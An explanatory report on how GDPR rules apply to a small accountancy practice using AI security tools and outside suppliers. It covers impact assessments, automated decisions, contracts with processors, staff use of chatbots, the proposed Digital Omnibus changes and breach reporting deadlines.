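Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks and sets out the safeguards. If the risk would still be high with those safeguards, the firm must consult its supervisory authority before starting the processing.

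The article lists three cases in which a firm always needs an assessment: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects, large-scale use of special-category data, and large-scale monitoring of a public area. For other cases, the supervisory authorities' 2017 guidelines list nine signs of high risk, and processing that shows two of them will usually need an assessment. The table applies these signs to the practice.

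| Sign of high risk | Spam filter | Tool that scores each employee's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating or scoring people | Hardly: it scores messages | Yes |
| Automated decisions with serious effects | No | Possibly, if it locks accounts or leads to discipline |
| Systematic monitoring | Arguably | Yes |
| Sensitive data | Yes, in some messages | Possibly |
| Large scale | Unlikely | No |
| Combining sets of data | No | Yes: log-ins, locations and file use |
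| People in a weak position, such as employees | To some extent | Yes |
| New technology | No | Arguably |
| Keeping people from a right or service | No | Possibly |

The scoring tool shows four of the signs, so the practice needs to carry out an assessment before switching the tool on. France's official list of processing that requires an assessment also includes constant monitoring of employees.

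The spam filter is a less clear case. On a strict count it could reach two, because it reads every message and some contain sensitive data. But the count is a guide, and a firm may depart from it if it records a good reason. An ordinary filter discards what it reads, makes no judgement about any employee and is familiar to everyone. A dated paragraph explaining this should be enough. A filter that also records who writes to whom, and in what style, is closer to needing an assessment, and a cautious firm would do one.

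For twelve employees and one tool, the assessment could be three or four pages long. But whoever writes it has to know what the tool collects and how it calculates a score, and the practice can only learn this from the supplier. If the supplier adds scoring through an update, the practice may not notice that it now needs an assessment.

### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and that affect the person's legal position or have a similarly significant effect (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement.

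A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to special-category data.

A firm cannot avoid these rules by having an employee click "approve". The authorities' 2017 guidelines required meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". A firm without a specialist will find this standard hard to meet. If the owner of the practice approves every action the tool recommends because nobody there can judge the recommendations, the software is in effect making the decisions.

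The CJEU widened the article's reach in its *SCHUFA* ruling of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation from anyone, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it. The same reasoning could apply to a security provider if its clients act more or less automatically on its risk scores to deny people something important.

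In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth EUR 10 a month after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the software had actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit the material to the authority or a court and cannot refuse to answer. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

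An adequate explanation from a security tool might be that someone used the flagged account at an unusual hour, from a new country, to download far more files than normal. Many tools can display reasons like these. If a tool shows only a score, the firm should avoid basing serious decisions on that score.

### A blocked email, a locked account and a dismissal

Article 22 will rarely apply to a blocked email. The sender can phone or write again, so the effect is usually minor. Exceptions include a filter that deletes a job application, or a client's instructions on the last day for filing a tax return. The practice can deal with these cases by holding suspicious messages instead of deleting them and having someone check the held messages every day.

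Whether a **locked customer account** has a significant effect depends on how long the lock lasts and what the customer loses. If the practice's client portal locks an account after an unusual log-in and the client can unlock it with a code sent to their phone, the effect is small. A lock that keeps a client from their records for a week, or ends the service, could well be significant. Rijo gives the example of fraud software deactivating a driver's account, and links an EUR 825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

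The practice could argue that locking accounts is necessary for its contract, since clients pay it to keep their files safe. On a strict reading, though, an automated decision is not necessary if an employee could have made it instead. The absence of staff at two in the morning is a fairly good reason for a temporary lock, but a poor reason to keep the account locked until noon. The safest design is for the software to lock the account and a person to review the decision the next morning.

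Dismissing an employee after an AI alert has a legal effect because it ends a contract. Suppose the tool reports that an employee downloaded 900 client folders at night, and the owner dismisses that employee the next day without further inquiry. Even though the owner signed the letter, a court could find that the software made the decision if the owner relied only on the alert. None of the exceptions fits well. Dismissing someone on an alert alone is hardly necessary for the employment contract, and the employee has not consented.

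Even if Article 22 does not apply, the dismissal may be unfair under employment law, and the monitoring that led to it may fail the *Bărbulescu* criteria. The practice should treat the alert as a reason to investigate. It can suspend the account, preserve the logs, and ask the employee to explain the activity, which might be a laptop backup or the result of a stolen password. Someone who understands the evidence should then make the decision, and a small firm may have to pay an outsider to do this. The AI Act has separate rules on AI that employers use to evaluate staff.

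According to Rijo, UK law has permitted significant automated decisions with safeguards since 5 February 2026, except where they involve special-category data. A British firm therefore has more freedom than before to automate customer lockouts, though it would still have to let customers challenge them.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The proposed change to impact assessments would probably help small firms most. Each national authority currently publishes its own list of processing that requires an assessment. The Commission proposed EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not require one, with a common template and method. If the lists stated that an ordinary spam filter needs no assessment, thousands of firms could stop trying to work out whether theirs does.

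The Commission also wanted to reword Article 22 as a list of permitted decisions. Under its wording, a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would strengthen the case for automatic account locks. The Council of the EU's explanatory note of April 2026 describes a compromise that keeps the existing prohibition and its limited exceptions. The compromise moves the clarification about contracts to a recital, so a firm could still use the argument, but with somewhat less legal force. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Council's October text and mentions no later change to Article 22 or to impact assessments. In Parliament, a joint draft report from June largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

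The Commission proposed a new article, 88c, confirming that companies may develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interests. In April the Council presidency suggested dropping it, arguing that data protection authorities already accepted this ground and that an article about one technology would not suit a law meant to apply to all of them. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported this as final. By June the idea had returned in the preamble of a draft mandate, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The text that the member states agreed on 21 October again has a full article on it, as Cornelißen reports.

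This would change little for a firm that only uses a security tool, because recital 49 already supports its interest and it would still have to carry out the balancing test. Suppliers that train detection models on their customers' data have more to gain. The versions differ on the right to object, which matters for security. The Commission's article made this right unconditional, so a dishonest employee could have used it to escape monitoring. According to Cornelißen, the October text refers to the existing right in Article 21, which allows a firm with compelling grounds to continue processing the person's data.

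The Commission proposed an exception to the rules on sensitive data for developing and operating AI. The Council of the EU kept it but limited it to data that are present incidentally and that the company did not mean to collect. According to Cornelißen, a company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. The exception would probably not cover the payslips and medical letters in the incoming messages that the email filter scans, because the recitals of the Council's June draft excluded sensitive data that a system receives while in use.

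The June draft would have relaxed the duty to inform people in simple relationships, such as between a craftsman and a client, but its recitals gave employment as an example of a field too data-intensive to qualify, so a firm would still have to give its staff full notice of monitoring. The October text would also let a service read information from a user's device without consent when technical security requires it. This could cover a client portal that recognises a familiar browser, though member states would have 24 months to put the rule into national law.

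Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, explains that the member states added a request for the Commission to report on whether the GDPR's obligations are proportionate for small companies. The report would not itself remove any duties, but it could lead to later changes. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, wrote in October that Parliament's position was due in February 2027.

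### The dispute over these changes

White reports that Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister whose government led the October talks, says the changes will reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness. Some businesses think the Council has given up too much of the original plan. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* calls the Council's retreat a step in entirely the wrong direction. The law firm Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* reports that the Commission itself feared the Council's June draft would undermine simplification and legal certainty.

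In a joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported common lists and templates for impact assessments. They saw no need for a new article on legitimate interests and AI, and asked for clearer limits on the exception for sensitive data, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Supporting the templates but not the article seems right for small firms. A common template saves them work without reducing protection for the people whose data they hold, and an article that repeats what authorities already accept would be of little practical help.

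Campaigners object more strongly. noyb's *KI* accuses the Irish presidency of putting AI companies' profits above Europeans' fundamental rights. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the Council's first compromise in March for removing several of the most dangerous changes, but still called for rejecting the whole proposal.

Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that a study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the Commission's proposal weakens workers' data-protection rights. Turki also notes that the Commission did not comprehensively assess the effects beforehand. These rights include access to one's own data, which Uber drivers have used to defend their rights at work. The Commission wanted to let firms refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer might have tried to use that wording to refuse an employee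 who wanted the logs to contest a dismissal.

The Council's June draft instead required the firm to show an abusive intention, and gave examples such as offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. That would protect the dismissed employee better, although an employer could still allege bad faith. The unions have good reason to care about the wording, because an employee who suspects that a security tool is scoring their behaviour may have no practical way to find out other than making a request.

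## Dividing responsibility between a small firm and its suppliers

If an employee of the accountancy practice asks for the data behind a behaviour score, the practice must reply, normally within a month. But the managed security provider holds the logs, and only the tool's maker may know how the score works. Under the GDPR, the practice is responsible for the processing and must have a contract, usually written by the provider, that obliges the provider to help.

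### Why the smaller company is the controller

Under the EDPB's 2021 guidelines on controllers and processors, the controller decides the purpose of the processing and its "essential means", such as which data to use, how long to keep them and who may see them. The processor may decide the rest, including which software to use and the details of security.

On that test the provider can look like the controller, since it probably set the filter's retention period before the practice bought the filter. The EDPB treats a firm as making the decision itself when it receives a description of a standard service and approves it. This is partly a fiction, because an owner who clicks "accept" has rarely thought about retention. The rule is still reasonable, because the practice's clients have never heard of the provider and only the practice can decide whether to filter their messages at all.

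In a 2023 case about a Lithuanian health app, the CJEU held that an authority may fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf, unless the processor acted for its own purposes or in a way the controller cannot reasonably have agreed to.

Article 32 also binds processors, and in March 2025 the ICO fined one for the first time. It fined Advanced Computer Software Group, an IT supplier to Britain's National Health Service, £3.07 million after attackers got in through a customer account without multi-factor authentication.

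If a small firm and its supplier are both responsible for a breach, a victim can claim full compensation from either. But the supplier, as a processor, is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or went against the firm's instructions, so the firm will often be easier to claim against. The firm can then try to recover the supplier's share, though a liability cap in their contract may limit how much it gets back.

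### When a supplier trains its models on client data

Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that decides the purposes of processing becomes a controller for that processing. The supplier of a security tool is most likely to do this by training AI models on the firm's data.

A provider that adjusts the filter to the practice's usual correspondents, and uses the result only for the practice, is still a processor. A provider that trains a general model on the practice's email and sells that model to others is pursuing its own commercial purpose. Many cases fall between these two. Every customer benefits when a filter learns from an attack on one of them, so a provider can argue that shared learning is part of the service. That argument is good for malicious links and the digital fingerprints of harmful programs, which rarely identify anyone, but weak for the full text of clients' letters.

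Under guidance that France's CNIL published in January 2022, a processor may reuse the data for its own purposes only if the controller agrees in writing. Before agreeing, the controller must check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, and it cannot give blanket permission in advance. The people concerned must also be told about the reuse. For the practice, that could mean informing several thousand people about a training process it cannot inspect. The practice would do better to refuse, or to buy a product that does not train on customer data.

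The member states' October text of the Digital Omnibus contains an article on AI and legitimate interests. It would make the supplier's position more secure because, as Cornelißen notes, it was disputed whether training on that ground was legal. In an earlier draft, from May 2026, the Council of the EU listed safeguards that should count in a company's favour, such as an unconditional right to object and respect for technical signals that limit the use of data for AI development. None of this would oblige the practice to hand over its clients' data. The supplier would have a ground for its own processing, but the practice would still need to justify disclosing the data.

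A supplier may reply that it trains only on coded data, which after the *SRB* ruling may not be personal data in its hands. But the court assessed the duty to tell people who will receive their data from the perspective of the organisation that collected it, so the practice would still have to mention the supplier in its privacy notice. Letters are also hard to code well. A letter about the only dentist in a named village still identifies the dentist after the software has removed the dentist's name. In April, the Council of the EU proposed that the EDPB issue an opinion on when coding prevents others from identifying people, which would help firms that cannot judge this themselves.

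### What Article 28 requires

The practice may use only a processor that offers "sufficient guarantees" of security and compliance. In an October 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that controllers must check this whatever the risk, although the depth of the check can vary. It also expects controllers to have the identity of every sub-processor readily available. A firm of twelve might reasonably do the check by reading the provider's security certificate and list of sub-processors, then emailing to ask where it stores the logs, when it deletes them and whether it trains AI models on them.

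Next comes a written contract, which electronic terms can satisfy. It must describe the processing, including its purpose and duration, the types of data and the groups of people concerned. It must also oblige the provider to:

- act only on the practice's documented instructions
- bind its own staff to confidentiality and keep the data secure
- help the practice with requests from individuals, breaches and impact assessments
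- delete or return the data at the end of the service, as the practice chooses
- supply the information needed to prove compliance, and allow audits

A **sub-processor** is a company that the processor brings in to do part of the work. For example, the practice's provider may use one company's device-monitoring tool, which runs on a second company's servers and sends alerts to a third company's language model. The provider needs the practice's written authorisation to use sub-processors. If the authorisation is general, the provider must tell the practice about any change and give it a chance to object. Each sub-processor must accept the same data-protection duties as the provider, and the provider remains liable to the practice if a sub-processor fails to meet them.

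Either side can face a fine of up to EUR 10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for operating without such a contract. The EDPB says that a supplier may draft the terms, but that a small controller's weak bargaining position does not justify accepting unlawful ones.

### How much a small customer can negotiate

Microsoft's *Products and Services Data Protection Addendum* is one of the contracts a small firm is most likely to have, because it covers Microsoft's office software as well as its security tools. The table compares its January 2024 version with Article 28.

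| Article 28 | Microsoft's standard terms | What the practice can influence |
|---|---|---|
| The processor follows documented instructions | The contract, the product documentation and the customer's settings make up the instructions | The settings |
| The customer can object to a new sub-processor | A customer who objects can cancel the affected subscription | Whether to stay |
| The customer can audit the processor | Microsoft chooses and pays independent auditors and shares their reports; a customer who needs a further audit bears its cost | Very little |
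| The processor deletes or returns data at the end | Microsoft keeps the data for 90 days so that the customer can retrieve them, then deletes them within another 90 | Whether to export and delete files earlier |

Microsoft also acts as a controller for some business purposes of its own, such as billing and financial reporting.

These terms cover each point in the table, and an expert might well find them better than anything the practice could draft. But the practice cannot negotiate them. If it objects to a sub-processor, its only real option is to move twelve people's email and files to another company within the notice period. Its right to an audit is worth little if the audit costs more than the software.

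Large customers can negotiate better terms with suppliers. In 2018 an assessment for the Dutch justice ministry criticised Microsoft's collection of diagnostic data from its Office programs. The ministry secured such terms, and in November 2019 Microsoft announced changes based on them for its commercial customers worldwide. A small firm can therefore benefit from a larger customer's negotiations, though it cannot choose what they cover.

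A twelve-person firm can hardly be expected to find faults in these contracts that even large customers with their own lawyers miss. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor found that the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke the data-protection rules for EU institutions. One reason was that the Commission's contract did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and for which purposes. The Supervisor closed the case in July 2025, after the Commission and Microsoft made changes.

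The practice probably has more influence over its managed security provider, especially if the provider is a local company with a few dozen clients. It could ask such a company to keep logs for less time or to name the people who can read them. Both sides could start from the European Commission's standard clauses for controllers and processors, which were published in 2021 and are free to use.

### Data that leaves the EU

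The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area. A transfer can take place even if the data stay on a server in Frankfurt, for example when the provider's support company in the United States opens a log.

The simplest basis for a transfer is an **adequacy decision**, in which the Commission finds that another country protects personal data well enough. The current decision for the United States, adopted in July 2023, covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The practice can use the US Department of Commerce's public list to check whether a supplier has joined.

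The framework may not last. The CJEU struck down its two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020, because of US surveillance law. In September 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to the new framework by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. Latombe appealed to the CJEU, but the framework stays in force during the appeal. Critics point out that in January 2025 the US government removed three members of the board that oversees some of the framework's privacy safeguards, which left the board without a quorum.

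Many suppliers include the Commission's standard clauses for transfers in their contracts as a second basis, in case the framework is invalidated. A firm that relies on these clauses has to assess whether the other country's law undermines them, which the practice could hardly do without the supplier's help. It is sensible for a firm of this size to prefer a supplier that offers both bases, store the data in the EU where possible, and spend the remaining time on passwords and backups.

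### When staff paste client data into a chatbot

None of these contracts helps if an employee uses a service the firm never chose. Suppose an employee of the practice pastes a client's letter into a personal chatbot account and asks for a draft reply. In the letter, the client explains that they filed late because of cancer treatment.

Surveys suggest that this is common, though few cover firms as small as the practice. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, surveyed about 600 companies with at least 20 staff in 2025. Eight per cent said their staff widely used private AI tools for work, double the previous year's share, and another 17% knew of isolated cases. Employers can report only what they notice, but a 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, published in 2025, asked employees themselves. Almost half admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, such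 as uploading sensitive company information to free public tools. That study covered firms of all sizes and also counted milder breaches, so it does not give a rate for small firms.

The practice is usually responsible for the pasted letter, because the employee was doing the practice's work. A written ban would not be a complete defence. In *juris* (2024), a German lawyer kept receiving advertising after objecting to it, and the company blamed an employee for not following instructions. The CJEU held that a controller cannot avoid paying compensation merely by showing that someone under its authority disobeyed. But an employee who used the data for private ends, such as finding out about a neighbour's illness, would normally be a controller too, although the practice might still have to explain why they could open the file.

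With a consumer chatbot account, the supplier's contract is with the employee, so the practice has no Article 28 terms, no right to have the letter deleted and no say in how it is used. The supplier may also be a controller if it uses the letter for training. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer chatbot whether it could train on their conversations. It said it would keep the data for up to five years if they agreed, and for 30 days if they did not. An employee's choice could therefore leave a client's medical history with the supplier for years. Business accounts generally come with a processing contract and exclude training by default.

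The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned in August 2024 that it had received several reports of data breaches caused by chatbots. In one, an employee of a doctors' practice had entered patients' medical data into a chatbot against the rules. In another, a telecoms company employee had entered a file of customers' addresses. The regulator advised employers to agree clearly with staff which data, if any, they may enter. It added that when entering personal data is the employer's policy, there may be no breach to report, but doing so is often still unlawful.

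A checklist published by Hamburg's data-protection commissioner in November 2023 recommends that employers provide work accounts so that staff don't use private ones, and that they switch off chat histories and training on their data. It also recommends that staff keep personal data out of their prompts. This last recommendation is the hardest for an accountancy practice to follow, because nearly every question concerns a client. Removing the client's name from a letter would help, but details such as an illness, a filing date and a town might still identify the person.

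Banning chatbots costs little, but staff who find them useful may move to their own phones, which the device monitoring does not cover. The practice would probably do better to choose one business service, check its contract and require staff to use it. If accounts cost EUR 25 a month each, twelve would come to EUR 3,600 a year, about 0.3% of turnover. The practice could then block consumer chatbots on its laptops, and staff would have less reason to get around the block. It would still need a short written rule limiting what staff upload, because even under a good contract, drafting two paragraphs does not require a client's whole file.

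If the employee has already entered the letter into the AI tool, they should say so quickly. The practice can have them delete the conversation and opt out of model training, then record what they entered and decide whether it has to report a breach. Staff will admit such mistakes sooner if they do not expect to lose their jobs for it.

### Proposals to move duties to suppliers

Article 25 of the GDPR requires **data protection by design and by default**, and it applies only to controllers. They must build the data-protection principles into their processing from the start and use default settings that limit it to what each purpose needs. A recital says that makers of products "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account, but this does not oblige them to do so. If the provider delivers a tool with two years of log retention and a working-hours report already switched on, the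 practice may infringe Article 25 by using it as delivered, but the provider does not.

In April 2026 the Cypriot presidency of the Council of the EU proposed adding processors to Article 25 of the GDPR. It argued that this would help controllers comply and agree contracts with their suppliers. The controller alone would still be responsible for deciding the purpose and means of the processing, and the processor would be responsible for the design of its service. Authorities could enforce the new duty with fines, since the GDPR's article on penalties already covers breaches of Article 25 by processors.

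The May draft kept the idea. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes it as a duty on processors to apply privacy by design to their "processing offers and services". But a new recital in the draft circulated by the Council of the EU applies the duty only as far as it relates to the processor's own obligations under the GDPR. This could remove much of the benefit, because the principles on collecting little data and deleting it early bind the controller. A supplier could argue that its own obligations mainly concern security and that long retention is the customer's responsibility.

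In June the presidency dropped another of its April additions, on the contact details of data protection officers. The Council of the EU's list of late changes to that draft does not mention removing the duty on processors, which suggests that the duty was still there. It is uncertain whether the member states' text of 21 October kept it, because negotiations continued after June. Rijo describes a failed attempt at agreement on 7 October, followed by further technical talks. Parliament could also remove or restore the duty, so a small firm cannot count on it.

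The case for extending legal duties to suppliers is strong for default settings. A supplier with 10,000 small customers can shorten a retention period for all of them at once. Otherwise each customer would have to find and change the setting, and most will never look for it. The supplier also knows what the tool collects, and a legal duty on the supplier would protect customers who have no power to negotiate.

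The arguments against the extension also have some merit. A supplier does not know every customer's purposes, and a 30-day deletion default that suits a shop could destroy evidence that a law firm needs. Some processors are small, including the five-person IT companies that look after many local businesses, and suppliers of any size may pass the cost on to their customers. A shared duty could also give each side an excuse to blame the other. The extension would not cover companies that sell software without handling their customers' data, though the Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for makers of such products.

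A new duty for suppliers also faces a political objection, because it would add an obligation when the Digital Omnibus is supposed to reduce them. In member states' comments of June 2026, published in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), Denmark complained that the changes to the Commission's proposal, taken together, left little simplification. Its examples concerned AI and biometric data, but the same complaint could be made about a supplier duty. However, such a duty can add work for a few suppliers and still save work for their far more numerous customers.

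On balance, the extension seems worth having if it clearly covers default settings for retention, access and staff monitoring. The practice would still have to choose its tools and explain them to its clients. Until such a duty exists, the practice has to ask for those defaults itself, ideally before it signs, while the supplier still wants the sale.

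## Reporting a data breach

The managed security provider may see an attack on the accountancy practice hours before anyone at the practice does. But the practice is the controller, so it must decide whom to notify and how soon. Articles 33 and 34 of the GDPR set the rules, and the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) explain how the supervisory authorities interpret them.

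### Which incidents are breaches

A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to personal data being lost, destroyed or altered, or being disclosed or accessed without authorisation. It can be accidental, such as when an employee emails a payslip to the wrong client, or deliberate, such as when a thief copies the payroll.

Many security incidents affect no personal data, so the practice does not have to report them under the GDPR. For example, the filter may stop a malicious email before anyone opens it, or an attacker may try passwords repeatedly and never get in. The practice's AI tools will flag many events like these.

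A firm can easily overlook a breach in which it only loses access to data. Ransomware that locks client files causes a breach even if nobody copies them. DPP Law, the Merseyside firm that the ICO fined in 2025, had not realised this and reported its attack 43 days after learning of it. The EDPB counts even a temporary loss of access as a breach, but not a planned shutdown for maintenance.

### What the firm must do after a breach

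| Duty | When it applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Record the breach internally | Always | None stated, but the authority can ask to see the record |
| Notify the supervisory authority | Unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it |
| Tell the people affected | If the breach is likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |

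The internal record covers the facts of the breach, its effects and what the firm did about it. If the firm decides not to notify the authority, it should also record why.

A firm has to report a breach to the authority unless it can conclude that a risk is unlikely. A lost laptop with a properly encrypted disk normally needs only an internal record, as long as the firm has a backup of the files. The EDPB warns that some encryption products protect a laptop only when it is switched off, not on stand-by, so the firm should find out which kind it has. If the firm sends a payslip to the wrong client, it may well have to notify the authority. If a thief copies payroll files and passport scans, the firm has to notify both the authority and the people whose data was copied.

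The notice to the authority describes the breach, its likely consequences and the firm's response, and includes a contact and the approximate number of people and records involved. The firm can send estimates first and details later. The EDPB says there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach, so a firm in doubt loses little by reporting early.

The message to the people affected has to be in plain language and should help them protect themselves, for example by warning them about false invoices. The firm does not have to send it if encryption made the data unreadable to the thief, or if the firm has since removed the high risk. If contacting everyone individually would take disproportionate effort, the firm can make a public announcement instead.

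An authority can fine a firm up to EUR 10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to give a required notice. It can fine the firm separately for the poor security behind the breach.

### When the 72 hours start

The EDPB considers a firm "aware" of a breach when it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The firm can first investigate briefly, and the 72-hour reporting period does not start during that time. The investigation has to begin as soon as possible and should continue long after the first alert only in exceptional cases.

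An **AI alert that nobody has read** probably does not start the reporting period, because nobody at the firm is yet certain that a breach has occurred. Even an alert that someone has read often shows only that an event was unusual. But the firm cannot safely leave alerts unread, because the GDPR calls for measures to detect breaches promptly, and the EDPB says that failing to act on an alert in time can itself count as a failure to notify. The alert also carries a time stamp, so an authority can easily see when the firm could have known. The EDPB recommends sending information about every security event to a named person responsible for dealing with it. In a firm of twelve, that will often be the owner, with a second person to cover holidays.

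If the tool's language-model assistant wrongly describes an attack as a harmless backup, and the owner closes the alert, the firm's legal position is less clear. The owner did not know of a breach, but an authority could ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the explanation without checking it. If the alert concerns client files, a phone call to the provider would be a quick way to check.

An **alert that only the provider has seen** does not normally start the practice's reporting deadline either. The final version of the authorities' guidelines says that "in principle" the controller becomes aware once the processor has informed it, whereas a 2017 draft treated the controller as aware as soon as its processor was. The provider must inform the practice without undue delay and cannot wait to assess how serious the risk is, because that is the practice's job. The GDPR does not set a limit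 in hours for this step, so the contract should set one.

The words "in principle" allow exceptions, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission found one in December 2020, when it fined Twitter EUR 450,000. Twitter's Irish company was the controller and its American parent was the processor. The parent was treating a software fault as a possible breach by 3 January 2019, but did not tell the Irish company until 7 January because staff had not followed the alert procedure. The regulator held that the Irish company should have known by 3 January. A small firm has much less control over an independent provider than Twitter had over its own group, so an authority might be more lenient. But a firm that never agreed with its provider on who would alert whom about a breach could expect similar criticism.

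### A ransomware attack on the practice

Suppose an intruder uses a stolen password to log in to the practice's network on a Friday afternoon, copies client files and then starts to encrypt them.

| Time | What happens | Who must do what |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 19:40 | The device monitoring detects the encryption, cuts off the laptop and sends an alert | Nobody at the practice has read the alert, so the 72 hours have probably not started |
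| Friday 20:30 | The provider's analyst confirms that client files are locked | The provider must tell the practice without undue delay |
| Friday 21:00 | The provider phones the owner | The practice is now aware, and the 72 hours start. The owner begins the breach record and has the provider disable the stolen account, save the logs and protect the backup |
| Saturday 10:00 | The logs show that payroll files and passport scans left the network | The owner assesses the risk to the people in the files, which is high |
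| Saturday 14:00 | The provider is still counting the files | The practice sends the authority a first notice with estimates, and alerts the clients whose payroll it runs |
| Sunday | The provider restores the files from the backup | The owner writes to the people whose passport scans or bank details were taken |
| Monday 09:00 | Staff return to work | The practice contacts everyone else at high risk, and staff answer questions from clients |
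| Monday 21:00 | The 72 hours end | A first notice sent after this must give reasons for the delay |
| Following weeks | The provider finishes its investigation | The practice sends the authority the missing details and completes its record |

The practice's main duty is to report without undue delay. On Saturday it already knows enough for a first notice, so it should not wait until Monday evening just because the law allows 72 hours. If a thief could use people's data immediately, the practice may even have to warn them before it tells the authority.

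The practice also has to send a separate notice of the breach to each client whose payroll it runs. It is probably a processor for these clients because it runs their payroll on their instructions, just as the security provider is a processor for the practice. Each client then has its own 72 hours to report the breach. If 60 of the 900 clients use the payroll service, one attack could lead to 61 notices to the authority. The practice can offer to send the clients' notices for them if their contracts allow it, but each client remains legally responsible for its own.

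The timetable also depends on the provider having phoned at 21:00. If it had only emailed the office, the owner might not have read the message until 08:30 on Monday. The guidelines do not say whether an unread email counts as informing the practice. If it does, the owner would have had twelve and a half hours left. The practice can largely avoid this problem by giving the provider two mobile numbers and asking it to phone about any confirmed attack. It should also keep the provider's and the authority's contact details on paper, since ransomware may lock the address book.

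Weekends count towards the 72 hours. The EU's general rules on time limits also require a period of two days or more to include at least two working days. The practice might therefore be able to argue for extra time after a Friday attack, but planning on that would be unwise.

The practice could have had much less to do if the attackers had stolen nothing. The EDPB works through 18 fictitious breaches in separate guidelines, as Wyrick Robbins' *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* explains. In one, ransomware hits a small manufacturer that had already encrypted its data. The manufacturer restores everything from a backup within hours, and its logs show that no data left the company, so it only has to keep an internal record. In another, attackers copy the identity and card details of thousands of a transport company's customers before locking its files, so the company has to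 tell both the authority and the customers. The practice's attack is much more like the one on the transport company. A firm without logs of outgoing data would struggle to show that no data had left, and having those logs is one of the more practical benefits of device monitoring.

### The extra reports under NIS2

A firm that is also covered by the NIS2 directive has to report significant incidents to its national cyber security authority or incident response team. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption to the firm's services, serious financial loss to the firm or considerable damage to others. It need not involve personal data, so a food manufacturer that loses control of its machines may have to report this under NIS2 but not the GDPR. A payslip sent to the wrong person would usually fall under the GDPR alone.

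The firm must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The practice's early warning would be due by 21:00 on Saturday, assuming the owner could tell at once that the incident was significant. NIS2 applies "without prejudice" to the GDPR, according to the text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, so a NIS2 report does not replace the notice to the data-protection authority. But if the data-protection authority fines the firm, the NIS2 authority cannot fine it again for the same conduct.

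A twelve-person accountancy practice would rarely have to file reports under NIS2, but its security provider might. Makers of digital products have also had reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act since 11 September 2026, according to Europa Press' *El Cyber Resilience Act obliga desde este viernes a notificar ciberataques* (2026). If the intruder had used a flaw in the monitoring tool, the tool's maker would have had to report it.

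### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would require a firm to notify the data-protection authority only when a breach is "likely to result in a high risk" (LexBlog, 2025). That is already the threshold for telling the people affected. The deadline for notifying the authority would become 96 hours. Firms would report to a single EU entry point run by the EU agency ENISA, which would pass the reports to national authorities, according to CENTR's *EU policy update November 2025* (2025). The proposal would also introduce a common form and a list of situations likely to pose a high risk, according to McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*.

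The member states disagreed most about the entry point. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden argued in the Council of the EU's *Non paper* (2026) that it "would only add more complexity" to handling incidents. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several governments also feared it could endanger information systems and national security. A single store of reports about unrepaired weaknesses would certainly attract spies and criminals. Denmark, which already has a national platform for such reports, commented to the Council of the EU that the entry point, too, offered too little simplification.

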